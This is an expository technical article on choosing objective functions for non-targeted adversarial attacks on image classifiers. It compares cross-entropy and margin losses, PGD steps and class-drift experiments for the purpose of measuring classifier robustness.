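# Objective functions for non-targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers

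## What a non-targeted attack has to achieve

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack alters an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered images "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one demonstration, the network AlexNet labelled a whole set of imperceptibly altered photographs "ostrich". A targeted attack aims for one label chosen in advance, such as ostrich, while a non-targeted attack, which many papers call "untargeted", succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label.

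The attacker in most of this literature is a researcher who wants to know how robust a classifier is. Random testing is a poor way to find out. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attacker who deliberately searches for the failure has a far better chance. The search needs a function to optimise, called the objective, and a badly chosen one makes the search miss errors, so the classifier looks more robust than it is.

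### From scores to a label

For each class i the classifier computes a raw score z_i, the logit. The class with the highest logit wins. To turn the logits into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials over all K classes:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a classifier knows only three classes, and the image shows a cat.

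| Class | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability p | log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (true class) | 5 | 148.4 | 0.867 | −0.143 |
| Dog | 3 | 20.1 | 0.117 | −2.143 |
| Truck | 1 | 2.7 | 0.016 | −4.143 |

The exponential preserves order, so the same class has the highest logit, probability and log-probability. Log-probabilities also preserve the gaps between logits, because each one is the logit minus the same number (here about 5.143). Cat therefore leads dog by 2 in both the logits and the last column. Probabilities distort the gaps, so cat leads dog by 0.75 but dog leads truck by only 0.10, although the two logit gaps are equal.

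### When the attack has succeeded

Write y for the true class. A non-targeted attack succeeds when some other class scores higher than y:

z_i > z_y for at least one i ≠ y

A targeted attack with target t succeeds only when z_t is higher than every other logit. If an attacker moves the example's logits for cat, dog and truck from (5, 3, 1) to (3.9, 4.1, 1), the label changes from cat to dog, which is a success for a non-targeted attack but a failure for one targeting truck. A non-targeted attack needs the cat logit to be lower than at least one other logit, but it doesn't need the cat logit to be low. The class with the higher logit may differ between images or change during an attack.

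Every successful targeted attack is also a successful non-targeted attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe that, as a result, researchers who propose a defence usually test it against non-targeted attacks, since a classifier that resists those also resists targeted ones. Researchers who propose an attack prefer to show that it can produce a chosen label.

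### The limits on the attacker

An attacker who may replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck can change any classifier's label. An evaluation therefore has to specify a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

For images, the attacker's capability is nearly always defined by a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed under some measure of distance. The L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, which can stay small even when many pixels move a little. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, at the L∞ budget of 8/255 on the public leaderboard that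 *RobustBench* (2020) introduced. Real attackers need not respect such norms, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited. They defend it on the grounds that a classifier that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs. For choosing an objective, the important difference is whether the attacker can compute gradients, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) names gradient use as a key criterion for distinguishing the two. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), considers black-box attacks more practical and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is that they represent the worst case. Someone measuring robustness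 wants to know the worst case, so white-box access is the normal assumption below.

### Why the attacker needs a substitute for the real goal

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, too many to try every combination. In practice, an attack uses the gradient of some function, which lists how fast the function rises as each pixel value rises. For a neural network, one forward and one backward pass through the layers computes the entire list.

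The success condition has no useful gradient. As a function, it equals 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. Suppose the first class is correct and the logits are (5, 3, 1), so the function equals 0. If a small change to one pixel moves the logits to (4.99, 3.01, 1), the image is closer to being misclassified, but the function still equals 0. The function is constant around almost every image, so its gradient there is zero. It has no gradient on the boundary between the right label and a wrong one, because its value jumps there.

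Attackers therefore optimise a surrogate objective, a function that changes smoothly or nearly smoothly with the pixels and should improve as the image approaches a wrong label. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard method as replacing the "impractical" yes-or-no loss with a surrogate. But *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can reach the best possible value of a common surrogate with an image that the classifier still labels correctly, even though an adversarial example exists within the budget. A better search procedure would not fix this, because the search has already found the surrogate's optimum.

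### Two ways to pose the problem

Let x be the original image, δ the change, and f an objective that the attacker wants to make small. (Many papers use a loss that the attacker makes large; flipping the sign converts one into the other.) The first form of the problem fixes the budget and asks for the best value of the objective within it:

minimise f(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The second form fixes success and asks for the smallest change that achieves it. Szegedy and colleagues began with this one, in a targeted version. Since "the label must be wrong" is as awkward a constraint as it is an objective, they moved it into the function, as a loss added to a weighted distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the weight on the other term and wrote:

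minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

Some attacks use an objective function f that is zero or less exactly when the attack succeeds. The altered pixels must also stay within the range of values allowed in an image.

The constant c sets how much weight the objective gives to getting the label wrong relative to staying close to the original image. If c is too small, the penalty for distance dominates and the attack barely changes the image. If c is too large, the attack reaches a wrong label but changes the image more than it had to. On handwritten digits, with their best objective, Carlini and Wagner found that values of c below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but produced larger changes. They therefore searched for the smallest c that succeeds. In 70% of cases the resulting change was within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% it was within 30%. They ran only targeted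 attacks, but the same method works for non-targeted ones if f is defined so that f ≤ 0 means that any other class outranks y.

The first form determines whether any change within a chosen budget ε succeeds, and the second finds the size of the smallest successful change. If the attacker could solve the second exactly, the result would also answer the first for every ε, since an image resists a budget of ε exactly when its smallest successful change is larger than ε. In practice, attackers solve both only approximately, and the choice of objective affects both results. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives in the second form and found that the quality of the adversarial examples differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst.

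### One step of projected gradient descent

The usual method for the first form is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard test. Under the L∞ norm each step follows the rule

δ_new = P(δ − α · sign(∇f(x + δ)))

where ∇f is the gradient, α is the step size and P is the projection back into the budget.

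In an example where the budget ε is 8/255 and the step size α is 2/255, two pixel values have so far changed by +7/255 and −3/255. The attacker runs the current image through the network, computes f from the logits, and runs the network backward to get the gradient. Say its entries for these two pixels are −0.004 and +0.9. To lower f, the attacker moves each pixel in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry. The step uses only the sign of each entry, so both pixels move by the full 2/255, although one entry is more than two hundred times the size of the other. The changes are now +9/255 and −5/255. The first exceeds the budget, so the projection returns it to +8/255, while the second stays at −5/255.

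Under the L∞ norm, the attacker can discard the sizes of the gradient's components because each pixel has its own limit, and changing one pixel less does not let the others change more. Under the L2 norm, the pixels share a single limit, so the attacker keeps the relative sizes, and the projection scales down the whole change if it exceeds that limit.

After such a step the logits might be (4.6, 3.3, 1.1). The label is still cat, so the attacker computes a new gradient and takes another step. The number of steps needed varies widely. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a budget of 4/255. For defended networks, some images took thousands of steps.

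PGD can also stall. Two common remedies are restarting from random points within the budget and varying the step size. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) automated the choice of step size in a variant called APGD, which halves the step when progress slows and resumes from the best point so far. They found APGD stronger than ordinary PGD on most of the models they tried. Doldo and colleagues dispute how much APGD adds and report that a fixed step often does as well or better.

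A better search only helps an attack maximize the objective it already uses. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of five images and found that the final values of their objective, the cross-entropy loss, were close together. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better. The result is good evidence that PGD had nearly maximized the loss, but weaker evidence that no adversarial examples remained, because an attack with a different objective might find examples that PGD missed.

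### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier keeps labelling correctly under every change within the budget. Checking every change is computationally intractable in general, so evaluators run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and for 40 of those 90 an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget. The true robust accuracy is 50%. An attack that finds 30 of the 40 gives a figure of 60%, and one that finds 38 gives 52%. No attack can give less than 50%, because each success is an actual error that anyone can check. The figure can be too high, however, because a failure may only mean that the search went badly. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and any mistake the evaluator makes in choosing the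 objective pushes it upwards. Gowal and colleagues warn of the "false sense of security" that can result.

Errors in measured robustness have been large. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with a stronger set of attacks, and robust accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested with attacks meant to be tailored to them. The objective is not the only cause. Croce and Hein also blame fixed step sizes and a lack of variety among attacks, and some defences distort the gradient. But in five of their thirteen cases, Tramèr and colleagues list a loss that was a poor proxy for success among the lessons. The problem is hard to see on undefended networks, where attacks take a median of three steps and a bad objective has little chance to do harm,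 but it appears on defended networks, where the measurement matters.

### What a good objective needs

An attacker should be able to tell from the objective's value whether the attack has succeeded. Carlini and Wagner require that f ≤ 0 exactly when it has. Tramèr and colleagues ask for a similar property, which they call consistency, meaning that better values of the objective should correspond to stronger attacks. Without consistency, even a perfect optimiser can fail to find the strongest attack.

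The gradient also has to give a useful direction at every step of the attack, especially at the original image, where the classifier may be very confident. An objective with its optimum in the right place can still be useless if it is flat for most of the way there. The yes-or-no condition is the extreme case, because it is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary.

Finally, the objective should not depend on arbitrary scaling. Doubling all the logits in the example, to (10, 6, 2), does not change the label the classifier gives to this or any other image, so its true robust accuracy stays the same. But the cat's probability rises from 0.867 to 0.982, and the gradients of an objective built on probabilities change. Multiplying the objective itself by a positive constant would not affect the PGD step above, which uses only the signs of the gradient. Rescaling the logits, however, changes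 how much each class contributes to the gradient, and can shrink the gradient until the computer rounds it to zero. The cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, which Tramèr and colleagues call the typical starting point, has this problem. Croce and Hein point out that it stays the same when a constant is added to every logit, but changes when the logits are rescaled.

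## Why lowering the true class's probability is not enough

The most direct way to attack a classifier that recognises a cat is to make it less sure of the cat. Attackers usually do this by maximising the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y (with the natural logarithm), which rises as the true class's probability p_y falls. Suppose that two altered versions of the same photograph both lie within the budget, and that the classifier gives them these probabilities:

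| | Cat (true class) | Dog | Truck | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Cat (correct) |
| Image B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Dog (wrong) |

Only image B is an adversarial example, but image A has the lower cat probability and therefore the higher cross-entropy. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would prefer A, even though the classifier still labels it a cat.

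Even after finding B, such an attacker would leave it for A. The attacker can easily prevent this by checking the label after every step and keeping any misclassified image, as Gowal and colleagues do in their version of PGD. But the check does not help an attacker who has not found B yet, because A still scores better on the objective.

The predicted label depends on whether "cat" is more probable than the most probable other class. The probability of "cat" determines only the sum of the other classes' probabilities, and that sum can be concentrated in one class or spread over several.

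### How far the true class's probability decides the label

In a classifier with K classes, the label is correct if the true class's probability p_y is above 1/2, because the other probabilities add up to less than 1/2. The label is wrong if p_y is below 1/K, because the K probabilities must add up to 1 and so at least one of the others is above 1/K.

For any p_y between 1/K and 1/2, the predicted label can be correct or wrong, depending on how the other classes share the remaining probability. If they share it evenly, each has (1 − p_y)/(K − 1), which is less than p_y because p_y is above 1/K, so the prediction is correct. If one class has all of it, that class has probability 1 − p_y, which is more than p_y because p_y is below 1/2, so the prediction is wrong.

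The same limits apply to cross-entropy. Below log 2, about 0.693, the label is always correct, and above log K it is always wrong. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove the equivalent statement that correctly labelled images have a cross-entropy below log K and misclassified ones have at least log 2. The undecided range grows with the number of classes:

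| Number of classes K | p_y does not decide between | Cross-entropy does not decide between |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (no such range) | (no such range) |
| 3 | 0.333 and 0.5 | 0.69 and 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.69 and 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 and 0.5 | 0.69 and 6.91 |

With 1,000 classes, as in the usual version of ImageNet, a classifier can label an image correctly while giving the true class a probability of only 0.002, if the other 999 classes share the rest evenly. The cross-entropy is then 6.21. The classifier can also mislabel an image while giving the true class a probability of 0.49, with a cross-entropy of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would rate the correctly classified image far above the misclassified one. These are extreme cases, and a trained network is unlikely to spread its probabilities so evenly, but cross-entropy can mislead over a very wide range of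 probabilities.

This problem doesn't arise with two classes, because any probability the true class loses goes to the only other class. Cross-entropy then equals log(1 + exp(−(z_y − z_other))), which depends only on the gap between the two logits and rises steadily as that gap closes, so maximising it is the same as trying to change the label.

Trained networks with more than two classes do produce such reversals. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 classifier with each of eight others. For every pair, they found an unaltered photograph that the network with the lower cross-entropy misclassified and the other classified correctly. They selected the photographs to demonstrate the effect, so we can't infer from them how common it is. They also compared two networks on one image, whereas an attacker compares many versions of an image under one network.

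### Why maximising an upper bound guarantees nothing

Cross-entropy is primarily a loss for training networks. Robey and colleagues argue that the property that makes it suitable for training also makes it unsuitable for attacks.

Let the error be 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Since a misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least log 2,

error ≤ cross-entropy / log 2

Training a network lowers the right-hand side of the bound, which is the cross-entropy divided by log 2. Once this is below 1, the error must be 0, so the label is correct. Robey and colleagues leave out the division by log 2, but it is needed with natural logarithms because a misclassified image can have a cross-entropy as low as 0.693.

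Raising the right-hand side does not guarantee a misclassification, because it is only an upper bound on the error. With 1,000 classes, it can be almost 10 while the error is still 0. Robey and colleagues conclude that the trainer and the attacker should use different functions. The trainer should minimise an upper bound on the error, and the attacker should maximise a lower bound, because the error is either 0 or 1 and must be 1 if a lower bound is above 0.

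Cross-entropy does guarantee an error once it exceeds log K, because p_y is then below 1/K and some other class must have a higher probability. The argument therefore matters most for images whose loss the attacker cannot raise above log K within the budget. A classifier that resists attacks well should have many such images.

Robey and colleagues also construct a small classifier for which the failure is complete. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three classes with the logits

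z₁ = −x₂, z₂ = −x₁, z₃ = x₁

Class 1 is correct. The original input is (0, −1), which gives the logits (1, 0, 0), and the attacker may change the input by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.8. These are the change that maximises cross-entropy and a change that succeeds:

| Change to (x₁, x₂) | Logits | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | (0.20, 0, 0) | (0.379, 0.310, 0.310) | 0.97 | Class 1 (correct) |
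| (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | (0.399, 0.147, 0.455) | 0.92 | Class 3 (wrong) |

The second input, x₂, controls the true class's score, while increasing x₁ raises class 3's score and lowers class 2's by the same amount. These two competitors are tied at the original input, so the effects of a small change in x₁ cancel, and cross-entropy does not change to first order. The gradient of cross-entropy therefore points entirely along x₂. An attacker who follows it uses the whole budget to lower the true class's score and narrowly fails to change the label. Using part of the budget to increase x₁ would have raised class 3 above the true class.

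The same failure happens at other budgets. In this classifier, the nearest wrong label is at a distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the change that maximises cross-entropy leaves the label correct until the budget reaches 1. Using cross-entropy to measure the smallest successful change would therefore overestimate its size by about 41%.

The classifier is artificial, and the example requires competing classes that are tied or nearly tied. It proves that the failure can happen, but measuring how much it weakens attacks on real networks requires experiments.

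### Class drift

An objective that ignores the other classes can make an attack take more steps than necessary, even if the attack would eventually succeed. Suppose a classifier assigns an image of a cat probabilities of (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) for cat, dog and truck, and each step of an attack lowers the cat probability by 0.05. If all of that probability moves to dog, four steps lead to (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) and a wrong label. If it is split equally between dog and truck, four steps lead to (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), and the label is still correct. An objective that depends only on the cat probability has the same value in both cases.

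Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call this problem class drift, in which the attack moves between wrong classes because its objective favours none of them. They tested a simple remedy on black-box attacks. The attacker briefly runs an ordinary non-targeted attack, identifies the most probable wrong class at that point, and continues with a targeted attack on that class without changing the target again.

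Tariolle and Yger applied the remedy to three attacks. The first, SimBA, comes from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It picks a direction from a fixed set, moves the image a small step along it, and keeps the step if the true class's probability falls. Otherwise, it tries the opposite direction. With the remedy, SimBA instead keeps a step if the chosen wrong class's probability rises.

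The second attack, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), recolours randomly placed squares and keeps a change if the loss improves. Its standard non-targeted loss is a margin, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. Tariolle and Yger replaced it with cross-entropy because the margin already includes the strongest competitor, which would have hidden the effect they wanted to measure. The third attack, Bandits, uses queries to estimate the gradient.

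The main experiment covered five undefended ImageNet classifiers and 100 images, with a budget of 8/255 under the L∞ norm. SimBA and Square Attack had 10,000 iterations per image and Bandits had 5,000. Each attack ran in three modes: non-targeted, with the switch, and with an "oracle" target. To find the oracle target, Tariolle and Yger first ran the non-targeted attack, saw which wrong class it ended up at, and then started again with that class as the target. No real attacker could do this without paying for the first run, but it gives a useful standard of comparison. In all there were 4,500 runs, with these success rates for the two attacks that do not estimate gradients:

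| Classifier | SimBA: non-targeted | SimBA: with switch | SimBA: oracle | Square Attack (cross-entropy): non-targeted | Square Attack (cross-entropy): with switch | Square Attack (cross-entropy): oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77% | 78% | 78% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% | 90% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 84% | 85% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% | 70% | 70% | 81% | 94% | 95% |
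| ViT-B/16 | 46% | 52% | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gains were large only on ResNet-50, where SimBA's success rate rose from 43% to 70%. An evaluator using the ordinary version would have thought that the classifier resisted attack on 57 of the 100 images instead of 30. Square Attack had little room to improve on the other four classifiers.

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 27 images in 100, because the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about five points. Tariolle and Yger also repeated the ResNet-50 experiment with five random seeds and found a significant gain each time. The six-point gain on ViT-B/16, however, is only six images.

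### What produced the gain

If a lack of direction is the problem, an objective that follows the strongest competing class should fix it without a switch. Tariolle and Yger tested this on ResNet-50 by giving Square Attack 15,000 iterations and changing only the loss. Non-targeted cross-entropy succeeded on 85.0% of images and the margin loss on 98.7%. Adding the switch raised cross-entropy's success rate to 98.0% but did not change the margin loss's.

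This comparison is the study's most direct evidence that the choice of objective matters, but the two losses may not have been tested on the same images. A rate of 98.7% is impossible with exactly 100 images, and the paper's significance test for the margin uses 74 cases. The difference of almost 14 points is probably too large for a mismatch to reverse, but its exact size is uncertain.

Tariolle and Yger found that aiming at a randomly chosen wrong class worked far worse than having no target, even though any fixed target also gives the attack a direction. SimBA's success rate fell from 43% to 14%, and that of Square Attack with cross-entropy fell from 81% to 53%. A target helps only if the classifier already gives it a fairly high probability.

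Finding such a target takes almost no exploration. Switching after 5 iterations worked about as well as switching after 500. Skipping exploration and targeting the most probable wrong class on the unaltered image also did nearly as well, with 79% against 80% for SimBA and 96% in both cases for Square Attack. Exploring for five iterations raised Square Attack to 99%.

On ResNet-50, SimBA always locked on to the class that had been the strongest competitor in the original image, so the leading competitor was stable at the start and seems to drift later. The locked class matched the class that the non-targeted attack eventually reached in only about 35% to 75% of SimBA and Square Attack runs, depending on the classifier and the attack.

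Tariolle and Yger also compared the directions in which the attacks moved the images. After 500 iterations of SimBA on ResNet-50, the angle between the changes made by the non-targeted and oracle attacks was about 80 degrees, so the two directions were close to unrelated. With the switch, the angle to the oracle attack's change was about 30 degrees. Some of that agreement is expected, because the attack with the switch and the oracle attack often targeted the same class.

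An earlier attack provides weaker evidence for the same idea. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, Kumar, Vishnu and colleagues (2021) changed SimBA to raise the probability of the most likely wrong class instead of lowering that of the true class. They report that their version succeeded in fewer iterations on 43 classes of German traffic signs. They give the comparison only as plots, for one small network, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

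A loss that depends on the highest-scoring competing class can also cause problems. When Andriushchenko and colleagues used a margin loss for targeted attacks, they needed more queries than with cross-entropy. They suspected that the highest class other than the target kept changing, so that successive changes to the image cancelled out. The highest wrong class can also change in a non-targeted attack, but Tariolle and Yger's result suggests that this did little harm, since holding the target class fixed gave no further gain once Square Attack used the margin loss.

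### Where the switch made no difference

The switch did not help Bandits. Its success rate on ResNet-50 was 25% without the switch and 24% with it, and on VGG-16 it fell from 49% to 41%. Tariolle and Yger argue that this is because an estimated gradient already gives the attack a direction. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

The null result on adversarially trained classifiers, which learn from adversarial examples, is the more important one for measuring robustness. Tariolle and Yger tested two of these classifiers on 50 images each and found no significant difference between the three modes. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of the images, and Square Attack with cross-entropy succeeded on 56% to 70%.

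They attribute this to how difficulty was distributed across the images. On the undefended ResNet-50, many images took between 100 and 5,000 iterations, so a better direction could save a run that would otherwise have used up its budget. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed on nearly all images, and only nine or ten took longer to succeed. The three modes failed on nearly the same set of images (22, 21 and 21 failures).

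Tariolle and Yger call the remaining images "genuinely infeasible", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. All three modes were black-box searches with limited iterations, so adversarial examples may exist even for images where all three failed. The sample was also only 50 images. Each image counts for two percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a difference of a few points, which would matter on a leaderboard. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that the large gain on the undefended ResNet-50 carries over to defended networks.

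All of these experiments used ImageNet, where the probability can spread over 999 wrong classes. Tariolle and Yger expect less drift with fewer classes but did not test CIFAR-10, which many robustness evaluations use.

### How much it matters when the attacker has gradients

The reported difference is much smaller for white-box attacks. Gowal and colleagues ran PGD on a wide range of networks and found that cross-entropy and the margin did about equally well on most of them, with the margin slightly better in some cases. They state this as a general observation, without a table comparing the two, but still recommend starting with the margin when tuning an attack.

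Le and colleagues provide some figures. They ran APGD on one ResNet-18 for each of three datasets, once with cross-entropy and once with the DLR loss, a rescaled margin. Robust accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Classes | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with DLR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 58.4% | 57.6% | 0.8 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 33.6% | 28.9% | 4.7 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 29.4% | 27.3% | 2.0 points |

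Cross-entropy made all three networks look more robust. On CIFAR-10 the difference is small, which agrees with Gowal and colleagues, but on CIFAR-100 it is not negligible. The difference does not simply grow with the number of classes. Class drift may not be the only cause, because the DLR loss also removes the effect of rescaling the logits, and one network per dataset is too few to separate the two explanations.

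SimBA checks only whether p_y fell, so it accepts a step that helps an unlikely wrong class as readily as one that helps the most likely one. The gradient of cross-entropy helps narrow the gap because it favors likelier competitors. Its component for each wrong class's logit equals that class's probability, p_i, so at (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) the attack gives three times as much weight to raising the dog's logit as to raising the truck's. When one competitor dominates, cross-entropy acts much like a smoothed margin. The preference disappears when competitors are tied, which is why the gradient did not help in Robey and colleagues' three-class example.

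## Writing the objective as a margin against the most probable other class

To check whether a label is wrong, an attacker only has to compare the true class, y, with the most probable of the other classes, the strongest competitor. The margin makes this comparison in log-probabilities:

margin = log p_y − max_{i ≠ y} log p_i

The margin is the true class's log-probability minus the largest log-probability among the other classes. An attacker can minimise it by lowering the first term, raising the second, or doing both.

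If the margin is positive, the true class scores higher than every other class, so the label is correct. If it is negative, at least one other class scores higher than the true class, so the label is wrong. If it is exactly zero, the true class ties with another class for the highest score, and the label depends on how the program breaks ties. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) avoids ties by requiring the margin to reach a small negative number.

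The margin correctly ranks the two altered cat photographs that cross-entropy ranked wrongly. Image A, which the classifier labels correctly, has a margin of log 0.40 − log 0.30 = 0.29. Image B, the adversarial example, has a margin of log 0.45 − log 0.50 = −0.11, so an attacker who minimises the margin prefers B.

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) subtracts in the opposite order, so a positive value means a wrong label. It also uses "margin" on its own to mean the distance from an image to the nearest image with a wrong label.

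### Why logits and log-probabilities give the same margin

Every log-probability is its logit minus the same number, log S, where S is the denominator in softmax. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels log S:

log p_y − log p_i = (z_y − log S) − (z_i − log S) = z_y − z_i

Since log S is the same for every class, it also has no effect on which competitor is the strongest. The margin is therefore exactly

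margin = z_y − max_{i ≠ y} z_i

In the running example, with logits of 5, 3 and 1 for cat, dog and truck, both versions give 2.

An attacker can compute the margin from either the logits or the probabilities, provided the classifier reports the probabilities precisely. Tariolle and Yger, by contrast, write that a margin loss requires the actual logits.

The probability margin, p_y − max p_i, has no such identity. In the example it is 0.75. Doubling the logits doubles the logit margin for every image, from 2 to 4 in the example, so the direction of its gradient doesn't change. The probability margin rises to 0.96, and the change differs from image to image.

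### Cross-entropy is a smoothed margin

Cross-entropy is closely related to the margin. To see how, take the log-odds of the true class, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all the other classes together. The softmax denominator cancels again:

log-odds = log(p_y / (1 − p_y)) = z_y − log Σ_{i ≠ y} exp(z_i)

The cross-entropy loss depends on the log-odds alone:

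−log p_y = log(1 + exp(−log-odds))

The right-hand side rises whenever the log-odds fall, so maximising cross-entropy and minimising the log-odds have the same optimum. In the running example, the log-odds are 5 − log(exp(3) + exp(1)) = 1.873, which gives the cross-entropy of 0.143 found earlier.

Some attackers minimise the log-odds directly. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) propose this in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* for a non-targeted attack on a detector of altered images. They estimate the probabilities from an image's nearest neighbours inside the network. Their targeted version minimises log(p_y / p_t), where t is the target. In their experiments, they use the network's second most probable class as t, so the objective is close to a margin against a class fixed at the start.

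The log-odds differ from the margin in one place. Where the margin has the largest competing logit, the log-odds have the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, usually called log-sum-exp. This is a smooth version of the maximum. For the competing logits 3 and 1 it is 3.127, slightly above the true maximum of 3. It can never be below the maximum, because the sum includes the largest term. It can exceed the maximum by at most log(K − 1), because the sum has K − 1 terms and none is larger than the largest. Therefore

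margin − log(K − 1) ≤ log-odds ≤ margin

Ding and colleagues prove the same bounds and call the smooth version the "soft logit margin". It differs from the exact margin by at most 0.69 for 3 classes, 2.20 for 10 and 6.91 for 1,000.

The actual gap depends on how probability is distributed among the wrong classes. If c is the most probable wrong class, the gap is log((1 − p_y) / p_c). In the example, dog has 0.117 of the 0.133 probability not assigned to cat, so the gap is only 0.127. The gap is zero when one wrong class has all the remaining probability, and it reaches log(K − 1) when all the wrong classes are equally probable.

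### When the two objectives agree

If the margin and the log-odds differed by the same amount for every image within the budget, they would rank those images identically. They disagree when the difference varies, because an attacker can then lower the log-odds by spreading probability over many wrong classes without bringing any of them closer in probability to the true class.

The bounds limit how much an attacker can lose by minimizing the log-odds instead of the margin. The image with the lowest log-odds within the budget has a margin at most log(K − 1) above the lowest possible margin. This is because its margin is at most its log-odds plus log(K − 1), and its log-odds are no higher than those of the image with the lowest margin, which are no higher than that image's margin.

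A perfect search with cross-entropy can therefore miss an adversarial example only if the lowest margin within the budget is between −log(K − 1) and 0. With 10 classes, the search is guaranteed to succeed if some allowed change would make a wrong class more than nine times as probable as the true class. With 1,000 classes, the ratio must exceed 999. The guarantee does not cover images that the attacker can only just push over the boundary, and these may be many of the breakable images on a well-defended classifier.

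Real searches are imperfect, so gradient directions matter too. The margin's gradient is the gradient of z_y minus the gradient of the strongest competitor's logit. The gradient of the log-odds instead subtracts a weighted average of the gradients of all the competitors' logits, where each weight is that class's share of the total probability on the incorrect classes. In the example, dog has a weight of 0.88 and truck 0.12.

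Suppose increasing a pixel raises the cat logit at a rate of 0.2 and the dog logit at 0.5, and lowers the truck logit at 3. The margin changes at a rate of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so an attacker who minimises it increases the pixel. The log-odds change at about 0.2 − 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 3 = +0.12, so an attacker who uses cross-entropy decreases the pixel. Reversing the direction took a large effect on truck because dog has most of the weight. Much smaller effects are enough when several competitors have similar probabilities.

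Replacing cross-entropy with the log-odds would not fix this. Ding and colleagues show that the cross-entropy gradient is parallel to the log-odds gradient and 1 − p_y times as large. PGD under the L∞ norm uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so its steps are identical for both objectives unless the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

Experiments are consistent with the two losses agreeing on most images and disagreeing on some. When Tariolle and Yger compared them in Square Attack, the median successful run was about as long with cross-entropy (335 iterations) as with the margin (366), so the margin's higher success rate came mainly from images on which cross-entropy failed. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, report similar performance for the two losses in attacks that try to fool an unknown network by fooling several known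 ones at once. The two experiments involve different tasks, and neither measures the robust accuracy of a defended classifier.

### From the targeted hinge to its non-targeted mirror image

The margin came into wide use through the attack of Carlini and Wagner, who wrote it for a chosen target t:

f = max(max_{i ≠ t} z_i − z_t, −κ)

The inner difference is the margin of class t with its sign reversed, so it is negative when t scores higher than every other class. The outer maximum keeps the function at or above −κ, where κ ≥ 0 is a constant. A function that falls and then stays flat like this is called a hinge.

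A non-targeted attacker wants the true class to lose, not a target to win, so the sign is not reversed and y takes the place of t:

f = max(z_y − max_{i ≠ y} z_i, −κ)

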